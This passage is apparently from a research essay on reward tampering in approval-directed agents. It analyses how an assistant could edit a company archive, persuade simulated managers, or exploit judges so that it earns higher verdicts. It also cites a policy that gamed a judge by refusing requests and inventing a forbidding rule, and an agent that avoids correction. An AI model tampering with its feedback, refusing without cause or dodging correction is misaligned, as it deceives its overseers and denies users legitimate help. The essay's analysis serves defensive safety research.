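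Decoupling also lets designers detect distortions of this kind. Because the agent draws its query and its executed action independently, each step is a randomized experiment. Designers can compare verdicts on x1 from steps when the agent executed x1 with those from steps when it executed x0, and likewise for verdicts on x0. In the self-aggrandizing example, executing x1 raises the verdict on x1 from 0 to 10 and leaves the verdict on x0 at 1. If the bonus were the same for every query, both verdicts would rise by 10. The test needs repeated queries from similar states, and it is slow for rare actions because an agent that chooses x1 5% of the time both asks about it and executes it in only one of every 400 steps on average.

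### Judging two queries together

An offset that cancels on average still adds noise. Subtracting verdicts on queries from the same state, already suggested as a remedy for outdated queries, removes this noise too. Suppose the agent draws two queries, k₁ and k₂, independently and submits both to the same deliberation, so that their verdicts share the same offset. The update is

½ × (difference between the verdicts) × (∇ log π(k₁ | s) − ∇ log π(k₂ | s))

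which moves the policy toward the query with the higher verdict and away from the other. Its average is the same as the true average update for a single query. In the original two-action example, where x1 adds 10 to every verdict, it took about 220 single verdicts for the drift away from tampering to match the noise. With pairs, it takes one. A pair that contains the same query twice teaches the learner nothing, and such pairs become common as the policy settles on one action.

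The subtraction must happen after the last point where tampering can occur. If the deliberation sends only the difference, a bonus added on the way back changes that difference, and the noise returns. If it sends both verdicts, they should travel by the same route at the same time so that the agent can't tamper with only one.

Pairing doesn't remove a multiplier m, which scales the difference by m. Dividing the difference by its own size would remove any positive multiplier, but it would also remove information about how much is at stake, such as Hugh's rating of −1,000 for crossing an unsafe bridge. Pairing also doesn't help with self-aggrandizing actions. If executing x1 adds 10 only to the verdict on x1, the average difference in favor of x1 is still 10p − 1, so the threshold is still p = 0.1.

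Having the same deliberators judge both queries also creates a new problem, because one query can affect the verdict on the other. Suppose the description of x1 emphasizes the faults of every alternative, so that any query judged beside it loses 2 points. The deliberators then give x0 a verdict of 1 − 2 = −1 and x1 a verdict of 0, and a learner that subtracts the verdicts moves toward x1.

Without the subtraction, this effect would cancel. Each query's companion is drawn independently, so x0 and x1 both lose 2p points on average, and x0 stays 1 point ahead. Subtracting removes the shared offset but rewards a query that lowers its companion's score.

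To avoid this, two copies of the deliberation could start from the same sealed record and each judge one query without seeing the other. The copies would then send their verdicts together, and the learner would subtract one from the other on arrival. An offset added to both verdicts in transit would still cancel exactly, but an error that arose in only one copy would remain.

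## Changes to the world from which the deliberation starts

Two sealed copies of a deliberation start from the same record, so they share any flaws in it. The agent's earlier actions have already helped shape that record.

In the formal model, this isn't corruption, because the true verdict δ(s, k) is defined for the world as it stands when the agent submits the query. Suppose the personal assistant gets its user hooked on a game on Monday. On Friday the designers save a record of him, and simulated copies of him consider the query "recommend this game". They rate it highly, and their verdict reaches the learner unchanged. By definition, this verdict is true and the corruption is zero. Proposition 7 then guarantees only that the agent learns, on average, what a hooked user wants.

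Kumar and colleagues use the user's idealized preferences from before any manipulation as their standard. But when they describe how a designer might collect feedback from him, they use his satisfaction in the current state. The two standards agree until someone manipulates him. If one instead counts Friday's enthusiasm as corruption, because it departs from what he would have thought before Monday, then the corruption depends on the query, since the enthusiasm raises the verdict on the game but not the verdict on paying a bill. The guarantee would then no longer apply. This argument uses the definitions in the two 2020 papers but is not taken from either.

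### What the agent can alter

A deliberation takes up to three things from the world: the people it simulates, a file of facts such as letters and accounts, and, if it is open, live sources that the deliberators consult. The protections discussed so far affect each differently.

| | Sealing | Decoupling | Myopic optimization |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People simulated** | Keeps out later changes to them but preserves earlier ones | Does nothing about earlier changes, which affect every query in that state | Gives no credit for the later verdicts of people the agent has changed |
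| **File of facts** | Keeps out later edits but preserves earlier ones, which designers may find by comparing old copies | Does nothing about earlier edits, for the same reason | Gives no credit for later verdicts based on an edited file |
| **Live sources** | Cuts them off | Cancels changes that raise all verdicts equally, but not changes that favor particular queries | Gives no credit for changes that only later deliberations will come across |

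Decoupling works by comparing queries made in the same state, and every query on Friday goes to the same hooked user. Myopic optimization removes a reason to create an altered state, but it doesn't repair one that already exists. The agent may have created that state while exploring at random, or an advertiser may have.

If the agent has falsified a file, designers can compare it with backups, and a careful deliberator may notice that two documents disagree. A change to the deliberator is harder to correct, because the changed person would have to notice it.

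### An assistant that can edit the company archive

The following example is not from any published paper. A company trains an assistant on ratings from simulated managers. Their deliberation is sealed and starts from a copy of the company archive that the designers save just before the assistant acts. At each step the assistant can do useful work, which the managers rate 1, or edit the archive to make its own past performance look better, which they rate 0. After an edit, the managers think so highly of the assistant that they rate either action 5 points higher at the next step.

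An ordinary learner with a discount factor of 0.9 compares

work: 1

edit: 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5

leaving out the later verdicts that are the same in both cases. It prefers editing by 3.5 points. Any learner that counts the next verdict at more than a fifth of its value would also prefer editing. If the edit raised all later verdicts instead of only the next ones, it would be worth 5 × (0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 45.

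The seal doesn't help, because the next record contains the edit. Myopic optimization does, because with a discount factor of 0, work is worth 1 and editing is worth 0.

Decoupling alone does not remove the incentive. A decoupled learner that counts later verdicts has to credit them to either the executed action or the query. Only the executed action changes the next state, so a learner that plans ahead has to credit the executed action, and editing still earns 4.5. If the learner credited the query instead, the next verdict would cancel on average because it doesn't depend on the query, and the learner would in effect be myopic, whatever its discount factor.

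### When an edit changes the ranking

So far the edit has raised all verdicts equally, so the managers' ranking of actions has stayed correct. Now suppose the archive contains complaints about a supplier whose contract is about to expire. The assistant can ask for competing bids (A) or renew the contract (B). If someone deletes the complaints, the managers' verdicts change:

| | A: ask for bids | B: renew the contract |
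|---|---|---|
| **Original archive** | 1 | 0 |
| **Edited archive** | 1 | 3 |

A myopic, decoupled learner will learn to renew the contract when the archive has lost the complaints. This is correct behavior under the published definitions, because 3 is the true verdict in that state.

If the policy can tell the two states apart, it will still ask for bids when the archive is intact. But the policy may see only the latest email, while the managers read the whole archive. It then has to choose in the same way in both states. If a fraction q of its visits are to edited states, the average verdicts are

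A: 1

B: 3q

B has the higher average rating once q exceeds one third. If 40% of visits are to edited states, B averages 1.2, and the assistant learns to renew the contract every time. This includes the 60% of cases in which the managers can read the complaints and would rate renewal 0.

This can happen without the assistant deleting anything. But suppose that renewing the contract also installs the supplier's own filing software, which hides the complaints until the next step. Then q is how often the assistant renews, and one third becomes a tipping point like the one for self-aggrandizing actions. Because the bonus arrives one step later, the seal, the separate draws and myopic optimization don't prevent it.

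### How the incentive to edit can return

Myopic optimization removes the gain of 4.5 only if the edit and the verdicts it raises belong to different actions. A single "high-level" action, such as an instruction to a lower-level controller, can include both. Suppose each instruction covers two steps, and the designers score it by adding the managers' verdicts on the two steps. Working twice scores 1 + 1 = 2, while editing and then working scores 0 + (1 + 5) = 6, so a learner that ignores everything after the current instruction will still choose the edit.

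The designers can prevent this by having the managers judge the whole instruction once, using a record made before it was issued. The managers then have to foresee everything the instruction will lead to. The controller is a separate risk, because Uesato and colleagues imagine one whose training was not myopic. If that training rewarded edits, the controller may make them whenever an instruction gives it the chance.

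The incentive can also return through an outer training loop, a process that chooses among learners or adjusts how they learn. In Krueger and colleagues' work on hidden incentives, an incentive is present if some behavior would improve performance, and hidden if the learner behaves as though it were absent. By this definition, myopic optimization hides the incentive to edit the archive without removing it, because an edit would still raise later verdicts. A change to the training process can reveal the incentive even if the feedback stays the same.

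The main example is population-based training. Several learners train in parallel, and at regular intervals the worst-performing 20% are replaced by copies of learners from the top 20%, with random changes to settings such as the learning rate. The process includes no instruction to plan ahead, but it measures performance after a learner's earlier behavior has had time to affect the environment.

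In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so its best prediction is zero for each. If it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes exactly zero on the next step, which reduces the error on that step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current step's average squared error. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent almost never predicted above 0.5 to get the easier next step. Learners trained with population-based training often did when the populations were large, especially when selection happened at short intervals.

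Krueger and colleagues suggest two causes. Selection may reward results over several steps, or it may pick up a correlation between what a learner does now and what it did before. To test the first explanation, they replaced population-based training with an outer loop that maximized total reward over an interval. In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, this loop revealed the incentive only when the interval was longer than one step. Population-based training revealed it even with a one-step interval, which suggests that correlation matters too. In three of five runs, correlation alone was enough to keep a myopic Q-learner cooperating. Similarly, an assistant that often renews the contract is repeatedly in states that its earlier renewals have altered.

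The same selection could favor editing the archive. Suppose the company trains 20 assistants with myopic, decoupled approval, each with its own copy of the archive. Every month it replaces the assistants with the lowest average verdicts by copies of those with the highest. In the example where an edit raises all verdicts by 5, an assistant that edits in a fraction p of its steps has an average verdict of

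(1 − p) + 5p = 1 + 4p

An assistant that edits a tenth of the time gets an average verdict of 1.4, and one that never edits gets an average of 1. Training makes each assistant edit less, but selection favors the ones that edit more, so the result depends on which effect is stronger. Choosing the assistant with the highest average verdict from several finished ones is the same kind of selection, done once.

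The company could instead rank the assistants on verdicts that all start from an archive none of them can edit. The average is then 1 − p, which favors assistants that don't edit. Rotating the assistants among the archives, as Krueger and colleagues did with their learners, would have a similar effect, because an edit would benefit whichever competitor came next. Rotation might not be enough, since cooperation in their prisoner's dilemma still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and selection at every step.

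They also tested population-based training in a simulation of content recommendation. It made the recommendations accurate sooner, but it also changed the users' interests more. This extra change appeared only in learners that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak learners could miss a hidden incentive that stronger ones act on.

### An older starting record

The simplest defense is to start every deliberation from a record that the designers saved before they deployed the assistant, so nothing the assistant does can enter it. But the managers won't know about anything that has happened since, such as a supplier's bankruptcy in March.

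A record that is always a fixed number of steps old stays fresher, but it only postpones the effect of an edit. If the record is L steps older than before, an edit raises verdicts L steps later. A learner with a discount factor of 0.9 then values the extra 5 points at 5 × 0.9ᴸ⁺¹. With L = 15 this is about 0.93, just under the 1 point it gives up by not working. If the edit raises all later verdicts, L must be at least 37 to remove the incentive. A myopic learner has no such incentive even without the delay, but it will still train on the edited archive once the edit reaches the record.

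Designers could use an old record of the managers and a new file of facts. This protects the managers' values, but not the file, from the assistant. It also prevents the simulated managers from changing their minds for good reasons.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes an alternative to freezing the record. The agent predicts what its reward function would have become if it had followed a fixed, harmless policy, and uses that function. For the archive, this would mean that the designers keep updating the record, but only with changes that would have happened without the assistant's interference. This requires a good prediction of what would have happened without it. It can also exclude real corrections. If the managers learn that a supplier's parts are faulty only because the assistant tested them, a record of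 the world without those tests will not contain the discovery.

### Verdicts from other states

The managers could also judge the contract from a record of a different state, as in the decoupled reinforcement learning that Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2017. Their model has an advantage here because each state's reward is fixed, and corruption depends on the state from which the agent observes that reward. Deleting the complaints then distorts the observation without changing the true verdict.

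Suppose five branch offices keep separate copies of the archive, and someone has edited at most two of them. If the managers judge the renewal once from each copy, at least three of the five verdicts will be correct, so a majority vote will give the right answer. The vote fails if the copies synchronize, because one edit then reaches all five.

Copies from different dates are a poor substitute for copies from different offices. If someone deletes the complaints on day 30 and nobody restores them, then by day 100 they are missing from 71 of the 100 daily records, so most of the records are wrong. Everitt and colleagues assume that only a limited number of states are corrupt. That assumption suits a robot whose sensor fails in the shower, but it doesn't suit a change that lasts.

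Their other route is a safe state, where the designers have made sure that the agent observes rewards correctly. Their example is an agent back in the laboratory that built it. For the assistant, this could be an archive that auditors have checked. A single safe record is enough, but only if it is relevant to the question. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that learns from watching a person's choices and still goes wrong, because the only state with evidence of the person's preferences is the corrupt one. Similarly, an archive audited in January can't help the managers judge a supplier that the company hired in March.

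### Scoring predicted futures with the present approver

An agent can plan ahead without gaining from a changed approver if it uses its present approver to score the futures it predicts. In their 2021 paper, Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimization, where RF stands for reward function, and trace it to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2007. In the first archive example, the learner would compare

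work, then work: 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9

edit, then work: 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9

The extra 5 points disappear because today's managers score both steps, and they have not seen the edited archive.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea in a small grid world where an agent is meant to move diamonds to a goal area. The agent can also push a word that determines what earns reward, and rocks are more plentiful than diamonds. The ordinary agent tampered with the reward and received more reward as a result. The agent that used the current reward function didn't tamper, and did much better at collecting diamonds.

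This method can make an agent resist correction. In another version of the grid world, the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks, and the agent's user will correct it if the agent visits him. An agent that foresees that the correction would make it stop collecting rocks will avoid the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest having the agent plan as if it would always keep its current reward function. It then has no reason to seek or avoid a correction, and in this example it meets the user and collects diamonds as intended.

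Neither version fully covers the archive. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with a reward function from tampering with the information it receives. Changing the managers' values tampers with the function, and editing the archive tampers with its input. If today's managers judge a predicted future by reading the archive as it would be then, an edit will fool them too. The designers would have to freeze the archive as well as the managers.

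The 2021 paper offers two remedies for false inputs. In one, the reward function receives the full history of the agent's actions and observations, so the managers would see that the assistant had deleted the complaints. In the other, the reward depends on the agent's beliefs about the world. An assistant that deletes complaints may still predict that the supplier's parts will fail, so deleting them would not increase its reward. But the managers would have to interpret the assistant's internal representation of its beliefs correctly, because it could be rewarded for beliefs they misread.

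The proofs also assume that the reward function does not directly affect the rest of the world, but a company archive does, because employees use it to decide which bills to pay and which parts to order. The assistant might therefore edit the archive for reasons unrelated to approval.

The method also takes a lot of computation when deliberations are long. If the agent compares 100 predicted futures of ten steps each, and the managers deliberate separately about each step, a single decision takes 1,000 deliberations. If someone has already edited the archive, the present approver's ranking is the wrong one.

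### Leaving some effects out of the objective

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a more general method that includes decoupled approval as a special case. The paper calls a part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate with bad results. One example is a person's political beliefs. The agent's objective ignores any benefit that an action brings by changing the delicate part.

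To calculate this, let Z be the delicate part of the world and ā a default action. The value of an action a is the total reward that would follow if the agent took a but Z developed as it would have after ā. In the archive example, Z is the archive and the default is to work. The agent therefore evaluates an edit as if the archive had stayed unedited, so editing is worth 0.9 and working 1.9, the same as with the present approver. The record doesn't have to be frozen, though, because the calculation lets Z change as it would after the default action.

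Farquhar and colleagues suggest estimating how Z would develop by simulating a trusted policy, writing a rule for how Z normally changes, or assuming that Z stays as it is. In decoupled approval, the delicate part is the process that produces the feedback, and the executed action serves as the default. Decoupling can't undo last week's edit because the query and the default both start from today's world, where the complaints are already missing.

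Their first experiment shows how such an agent treats a change that has already happened. The agent's task is to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route gives a reward of 1 and the short route gives 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push him into a river. An ordinary agent pushes him in, while the agent with the path-specific objective takes the long route. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, this agent takes the short route, which Farquhar and colleagues consider desirable in many cases. An assistant trained this way would have no incentive to delete complaints, but it would renew the contract if it found them missing.

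Removing an incentive also doesn't remove side effects. Farquhar and colleagues ran the content-recommendation simulation with the users' interests as the delicate part. All three ways of estimating Z slowed the drift in those interests with little loss of accuracy, and none added more than 15% to the training time. But the interests still drifted, as they did even with random recommendations, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Rotating learners through environments, as Krueger and colleagues had proposed, made the drift smaller at first but larger later, because rotation eventually made the recommendations more accurate.

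The method therefore makes an agent safe only if the delicate part is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to damage it. If the assistant's routine filing tends to lose old complaints, the archive isn't stable, and the assistant can mislead the managers without having any incentive to do so.

The calculation is also hard to do outside a simulation. Experiments alone can't establish how much of an action's benefit passed through the delicate part, except for effects that take a single step. Designers need further assumptions or a model of how the company and its staff would have behaved. They also have to decide in advance which parts are delicate, and Farquhar and colleagues describe this as a complicated ethical decision.

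### Useful work also changes later deliberations

A useful assistant should affect some later verdicts. Suppose a competitor forged the complaints about the supplier, and the assistant discovers this and removes them. The verdict on renewing the contract rises from 0 to 3, exactly as it did when someone deleted genuine complaints. The numbers alone don't show whether the assistant has misled the managers or informed them.

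The same is true of people's preferences. Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing an agent's incentive to change someone's preferences from giving it an incentive to preserve them. They often favor removing the incentive to change them, because people should be able to change their minds in response to good arguments or evidence.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) studies this problem in a model where the person's reward function can change and the AI can influence the change. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In their example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob currently wants it never to do this, but if he became a conspiracy theorist, he would want it always to. He would return to his original views if the AI then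 did nothing for a step.

Suppose the AI maximizes the total of Bob's ratings, each given according to his views at the time. His first exposure to conspiracy theories lowers the total by 100 points and each later one raises it by 100, so over more than two steps the AI does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist. A myopic agent would not expose him the first time. But if Bob already believes the theories, a myopic agent will keep exposing him to them, because he rates each exposure 100. Carroll and colleagues do not give this last result, but it follows from their example. Myopic approval with an up-to-date record of Bob therefore preserves whichever views he starts with.

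An old record has a related problem. If the AI always uses Bob's initial reward function, the result is good only if his initial views are. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in". They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of Charlie, a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot may encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

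Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematical structure as Bob's can make the influence seem desirable. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the model alone what the correct objective is, or whether Bob's original views should count instead of his influenced ones. They compare eight possible objectives, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously good. Each either leads to undesirable influence or is so cautious that it would have the AI do nothing in many situations. Carroll and colleagues remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles such cases.

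For the archive, the managers can make some of these judgments themselves. When the assistant submits the query "delete these complaints", a sealed deliberation starts from a record that still contains them. The managers can check whether the complaints are forged and consider how the deletion would affect their own later decisions. If the managers rate honest corrections highly and false ones poorly, the assistant will learn the difference through myopic, decoupled training. Relying on these judgments makes the method less appealing, because the approver now has to recognize tampering.

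Gradual changes are harder to catch. Suppose the managers accept any edit that would raise the verdict on renewing the contract by no more than 0.03 points. They judge each edit from an archive containing all the earlier ones, so none looks important. After 34 edits of that size, renewing the contract has a higher verdict than asking for bids, and after 100 its verdict has risen from 0 to 3. A second deliberation could judge the accumulated edits against the original archive, which would expose the total change. But the original archive goes out of date, and someone other than the assistant has to decide when to replace it. Any false edits still in the current archive when it becomes the replacement are then part of the new standard.

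## Whether longer deliberation makes the verdicts more accurate

Decoupling protects a verdict from the executed action, but not from the approver's own mistakes. The 2020 proofs by Uesato and colleagues exclude those mistakes by assuming accurate approval, meaning that the user knows the environment well enough that the action with the highest approval also has the highest expected total reward. A longer deliberation might come closer to that standard, but it also allows more time for mistakes.

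### Foresight without hindsight

The approver has to predict the effects of an action that the agent usually doesn't carry out, and longer deliberation helps it do so. A manager who has a minute to judge a supplier's bid may notice only that it is the cheapest. With a week and the company's records, she may discover that the supplier often delivers late.

A verdict's accuracy also depends on what the agent will do next. Uesato and colleagues point out that approval should ideally reflect the agent's current policy instead of the best possible one, and that people may find this an unnatural way to judge. Suppose switching suppliers is worth 5 points if the assistant then monitors the new contract and −2 if it doesn't, while keeping the old supplier is worth 1. If the assistant monitors 30% of its contracts, switching is worth 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × (−2) = 0.1 on average, so it should keep the old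 supplier. Deliberators who assume perfect monitoring would recommend the switch, which is better only if the assistant monitors more than about 43% of its contracts. If the assistant starts monitoring more often during a long deliberation, a verdict that was right when it asked may be wrong by the time the learner uses it.

Watching the outcome would settle many such questions, but that requires carrying out the queried action, which could then influence its own verdict again.

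Relying on precedent can also reintroduce hindsight. In a discussion of Christiano's later work, one participant imagined trying many measures to protect a network, using an imperfect detector to check for attacks. One measure happens to make the detector wrongly report no attacks, so it seems to have worked and he does more of the same. Simulated deliberators could make this mistake if their starting record includes the detector's reports, even if nobody has edited the record. Studying the reports for longer would not expose the error unless the deliberators also asked how the detector works.

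### Queries that persuade

An assistant that words its own queries writes part of what the deliberators read. It can submit "renew the contract", or it can add a page of reasons for renewing. If that page raises the verdict above what the action deserves, decoupling doesn't correct the error, and training makes the assistant more likely to use the wording that gets the highest verdicts.

One reader predicted that a search over actions would find one that brainwashes a simulated Hugh into approving. Christiano replied that such an action would do its damage when someone described it to Hugh, not when the agent carried it out. Sealing the deliberation therefore gives the real Hugh some protection, because only a number comes out and he never reads the description. But that number still trains the policy to prefer the action for reasons unrelated to its effects. Some agents also act by writing,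 and a letter that persuades simulated managers may also persuade the real ones.

Christiano also answered that Hugh should ideally be smarter than the process that proposes the actions. His plan, iterated amplification, uses the trained agent to help its own overseer, so the overseer's ability grows along with the agent's. Long deliberation offers a similar advantage, since the deliberators may spend a week studying a query that the assistant wrote in seconds. Another participant suggested that an overseer only slightly smarter than the agent might be enough, provided the agent has no information hidden from the overseer. But Christiano conceded that even if the proposing process is dumb, a long enough search will find actions that Hugh misjudges.

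The number of possible queries to search depends on their form. An assistant that chooses from 20 fixed instructions has little room for persuasion. If it can write any 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible queries. Designers could have a separate program describe each proposed action in a standard form, although the description might leave out good reasons as well as misleading ones.

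### How selection magnifies errors

A standard result about the largest of many random numbers shows how much a search can exploit an approver's mistakes. Its application to deliberation here does not come from a published paper. If many queries are equally good and the approver's errors follow a normal distribution, the query with the highest verdict is the one with the largest error in its favor. The table shows the average size of that error for a quick approver, whose errors have a standard deviation of 1, and for a longer deliberation, whose errors are half as large.

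| Queries compared | Excess in the highest verdict, quick approver | Excess in the highest verdict, longer deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| **20** | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| **100** | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| **10,000** | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| **2 million** | 5.0 | 2.5 |

Halving the approver's errors halves the amount by which it overrates the option it rates highest. The search would have to grow from 100 queries to about two million before the longer deliberation overrated its top option by as much as the quick approver did with 100.

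Longer deliberation helps more when the queries differ in quality. If the quality of 100 queries also has a standard deviation of 1, the query that the quick approver rates highest is on average 1.8 points better than a typical query, and the approver overrates it by 1.8 points. With the longer deliberation, the top-rated query is on average 2.2 points better than a typical query and is overrated by only 0.6 points.

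Decoupled training samples queries repeatedly and reinforces those with high verdicts, rather than picking the best query from a list, so errors that vary from one deliberation to the next tend to average out. The calculation applies to errors that recur whenever deliberators read the same description, which averaging ten runs of the same deliberation doesn't remove.

It also assumes that very large errors almost never happen. Suppose the longer deliberation halves ordinary errors, but for one description in 1,000 the deliberators follow a chain of arguments to a verdict 10 points too high. A quick approver might never have got that far. A set of 100 queries has about a 10% chance of containing such a description. A set of 10,000 contains ten on average, so its highest verdict will almost certainly be more than 10 points too high, compared with 3.9 points for the quick approver. The longer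 deliberation would then give better verdicts on most queries but produce a worse agent.

### Whether to train against an evaluator at all

Some critics think the problem starts when an agent chooses actions for the rating they will get. One of them compares two agents meant to collect diamonds. The first values diamonds, and the second values a high score from a program that grades plans for collecting diamonds. Training has rewarded the second agent for whatever raises the grader's output, so it may well plan to study the grader for weaknesses. The first agent has learned from experience to think of plans that involve diamonds. It could still misjudge a plan, but it doesn't search for plans it would misjudge. The critic counts approval-directed agents among those that value the score.

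A defender of score-seeking agents replied that they and agents that value diamonds both choose plans using a model that predicts or evaluates them. He thought the important factor was how well that model detects tricks, and that a grader that thinks carefully about a plan might give low scores to plans that would deceive or replace it. He also asked how training would produce an agent that values diamonds. The critic thought this would be easier than making a score-seeking agent safe, while the defender saw little difference between the two.

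Decoupled approval doesn't require an agent to value or predict its verdicts. But if persuasive descriptions have received high verdicts, training has made the agent better at writing them, whatever it values. As the defender says, longer deliberation makes the grader harder to trick, but it doesn't reduce the pressure to find a trick that works.

Another critic expected approval to favor persuasive futures over good ones, and feared that the result could be an idea that spreads like a virus. He still thought such an agent less dangerous than one with a reason to take over the world. He thought that predicting the result of very long human deliberation was worth exploring, but that if exact predictions are infeasible, it is hard to say what makes an approximate one valid without already having some other way to specify the goal. Christiano answered that an agent can treat the result of the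 deliberation as an unknown quantity and choose the action with the highest expected value.

Designers still have to decide whether a short deliberation is a good estimate of a long one. They could run a sample of queries at both lengths and compare the verdicts. A close match would suggest that short deliberations are good estimates for ordinary queries, but a sample taken before training would probably contain few of the persuasive queries that training later makes common.

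In 2026, a longtime skeptic of iterated amplification tried to salvage the idea of approval-directed agents without relying on amplification. He liked the idea because the supervisor would judge any plan to manipulate him before the manipulation took place, and would reject it. A sealed deliberation gives the same protection against tricks that take effect when the agent acts, but not against tricks in the plan's description.

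He pointed to two obstacles. First, an agent considers far too many plans for people to judge, perhaps billions or trillions, so designers need a learned substitute for the supervisor, and its judgments may differ from the supervisor's. Second, the supervisor's knowledge limits the agent, because supervisors can't evaluate an idea in physics that they have never heard of. Long deliberation helps with the second obstacle, since simulated deliberators could spend years learning the physics. But it also makes each verdict take more computation, which gives designers a stronger reason to train a substitute that needs less. The substitute would evaluate the agent's plans millions of times, and the agent would learn to exploit the substitute's errors, however good the original deliberation was.

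The skeptic found human pride somewhat encouraging. Someone proud of his honesty won't trick a friend he admires into thinking him honest, because he imagines what the friend would think of the trick. This suggests that a capable mind can work this way, but the skeptic had no plan for building one. A commenter added that nothing corrects the imagined approval if it drifts away from what is good.

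### When reflection changes the deliberators

One of Christiano's main concerns about approval-directed agents was that long reflection might change the overseer's priorities. He thought that after a very long time, or just from finding himself in a thought experiment, he might care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation, a belief that would be correct for participants in a simulated deliberation.

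He therefore preferred to ask what he would say "after a few hours", ideally spent at his desk under normal conditions. That answer is easier to predict, and a few hours leave less time for unexpected lines of thought. He expected overseers to become more powerful and more exotic over time, but in small steps, each with help from increasingly capable assistants.

If the deliberators lose interest in the outside world and give all actions nearly the same verdict, the agent learns more slowly but still in the right direction. If they acquire new priorities, their ranking of actions may change, in which case the agent will learn the new ranking.

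Longer deliberation could reduce the error from poor foresight while increasing the error from drift. As an invented example, suppose that after t hours of deliberation, poor foresight contributes 4/t to a verdict's mean squared error and drift contributes t/100.

| Length of deliberation | Error from poor foresight | Error from drift | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2 hours** | 2.00 | 0.02 | 2.02 |
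| **20 hours** | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| **One week (168 hours)** | 0.02 | 1.68 | 1.70 |

Here 20 hours is the best length, and a week is only slightly better than two hours. Averaging ten separate two-hour deliberations would do better than a single 20-hour one, with a total of at most 0.22, if their mistakes in foresight were independent. But some problems take more than two hours to understand, and a persuasive description could mislead all ten copies in the same way.

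Stopping early is also risky. The critic who worried about ideas that spread like viruses compared acting on people's short-term preferences to giving an ape the control panel for nuclear missiles. Christiano's earlier proposal used deliberation to define an AI's goal, and he wanted that deliberation to continue until it had settled enough. He also suggested that people may have conflicting preferences about their own preferences, which develop differently depending on the path their reflection takes. If so, two deliberations that start from the same record could reach different stable verdicts, and designers would need a rule for deciding which one counts as accurate.

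Drift may also be hard to detect. Christiano noted that an overseer with the wrong priorities has a reason to approve actions that look reasonable to Hugh, since otherwise Hugh would notice the problem and replace the overseer. He wasn't very worried, because a failed attempt to specify Hugh would probably not produce a different overseer of equal intelligence. His argument is less reassuring for a deliberation that drifts, because it begins with intelligent people, and their goals may change while they remain just as intelligent.

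### Experiments with more time to reason

Nobody can yet simulate a person thinking for a week, but language models that reason before answering provide some evidence about the effects of longer thought. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, let two early OpenAI reasoning models think for varying lengths of time while an attacker tried to mislead them. In one test, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage that the attacker controlled. The attacker tried to make them answer 42, for example, or the correct answer plus 1. In many tests, the attacks succeeded less often as the models reasoned for longer, with the success rate approaching zero.

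The exceptions matter more for approval. When the task was to refuse harmful requests, attackers could often word a request so that answering it didn't clearly break the rules, and more reasoning didn't reliably stop them. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge applying a law someone else wrote. Extra time helps the judge apply a clear law, but doesn't make an ambiguous one clear. Deciding whether a company should renew a contract is closer to the ambiguous case, because no rule settles how much a supplier's reliability is worth.

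Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that more reasoning makes smaller models more robust, but found that it consistently made models easier to mislead when the attacker could read the reasoning. Designers of a deliberating approver should therefore show the agent only the verdict. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust and the attack resembles its training data. Extra reasoning would therefore probably help less against a persuasive query unlike any seen before.

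In these experiments the model under attack didn't have to supply the rewards for training its attacker. A more direct test is to train one model on another's verdicts. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, taught small judges to imitate the ratings of a much larger model. They then trained other models on the small judges' verdicts and had the large model check the results. Judges that reasoned for longer agreed with it more closely. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the judges built from one 8-billion-parameter model scored as follows:

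| Reasoning effort | Average reasoning, in tokens | Agreement with the large model |
|---|---|---|
| **Low** | 43 | 79.9 |
| **Medium** | 200 | 86.0 |
| **High** | 982 | 89.3 |

A judge's agreement score on ordinary answers poorly predicted what happened when policies were trained on it. A 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason scored 87.8, higher than the medium-effort judge. But every policy trained on judges that didn't reason learned to exploit them, earning near-maximum scores from the judge while its rating from the large model fell. Policies trained on high-effort judges earned high ratings from both the judge and the large model.

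Liu and colleagues read the answers behind this apparent success for longer deliberation and found that one policy had learned to refuse the user's request, invent a rule that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The policy did this consistently in about 100 examples that they inspected, and the large model still rated it highly after they rewrote the large model's instructions to warn against the trick. The same policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark judged by a different model. The rapid rise in ratings began only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, so a shorter run might have missed the problem. More reasoning protected the judge from simple tricks, but training still produced one that fooled both the judge and the large model.

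### Stronger judges, panels and critics

Christiano's suggestion that the approver should be smarter than the source of the proposals has been tested on a small scale. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small language models on school math problems, using immediate yes-or-no verdicts from judges. The smaller model had half a billion parameters and solved 33% of the test problems before training. The table shows how often three judges from the same model family accepted its wrong answers.

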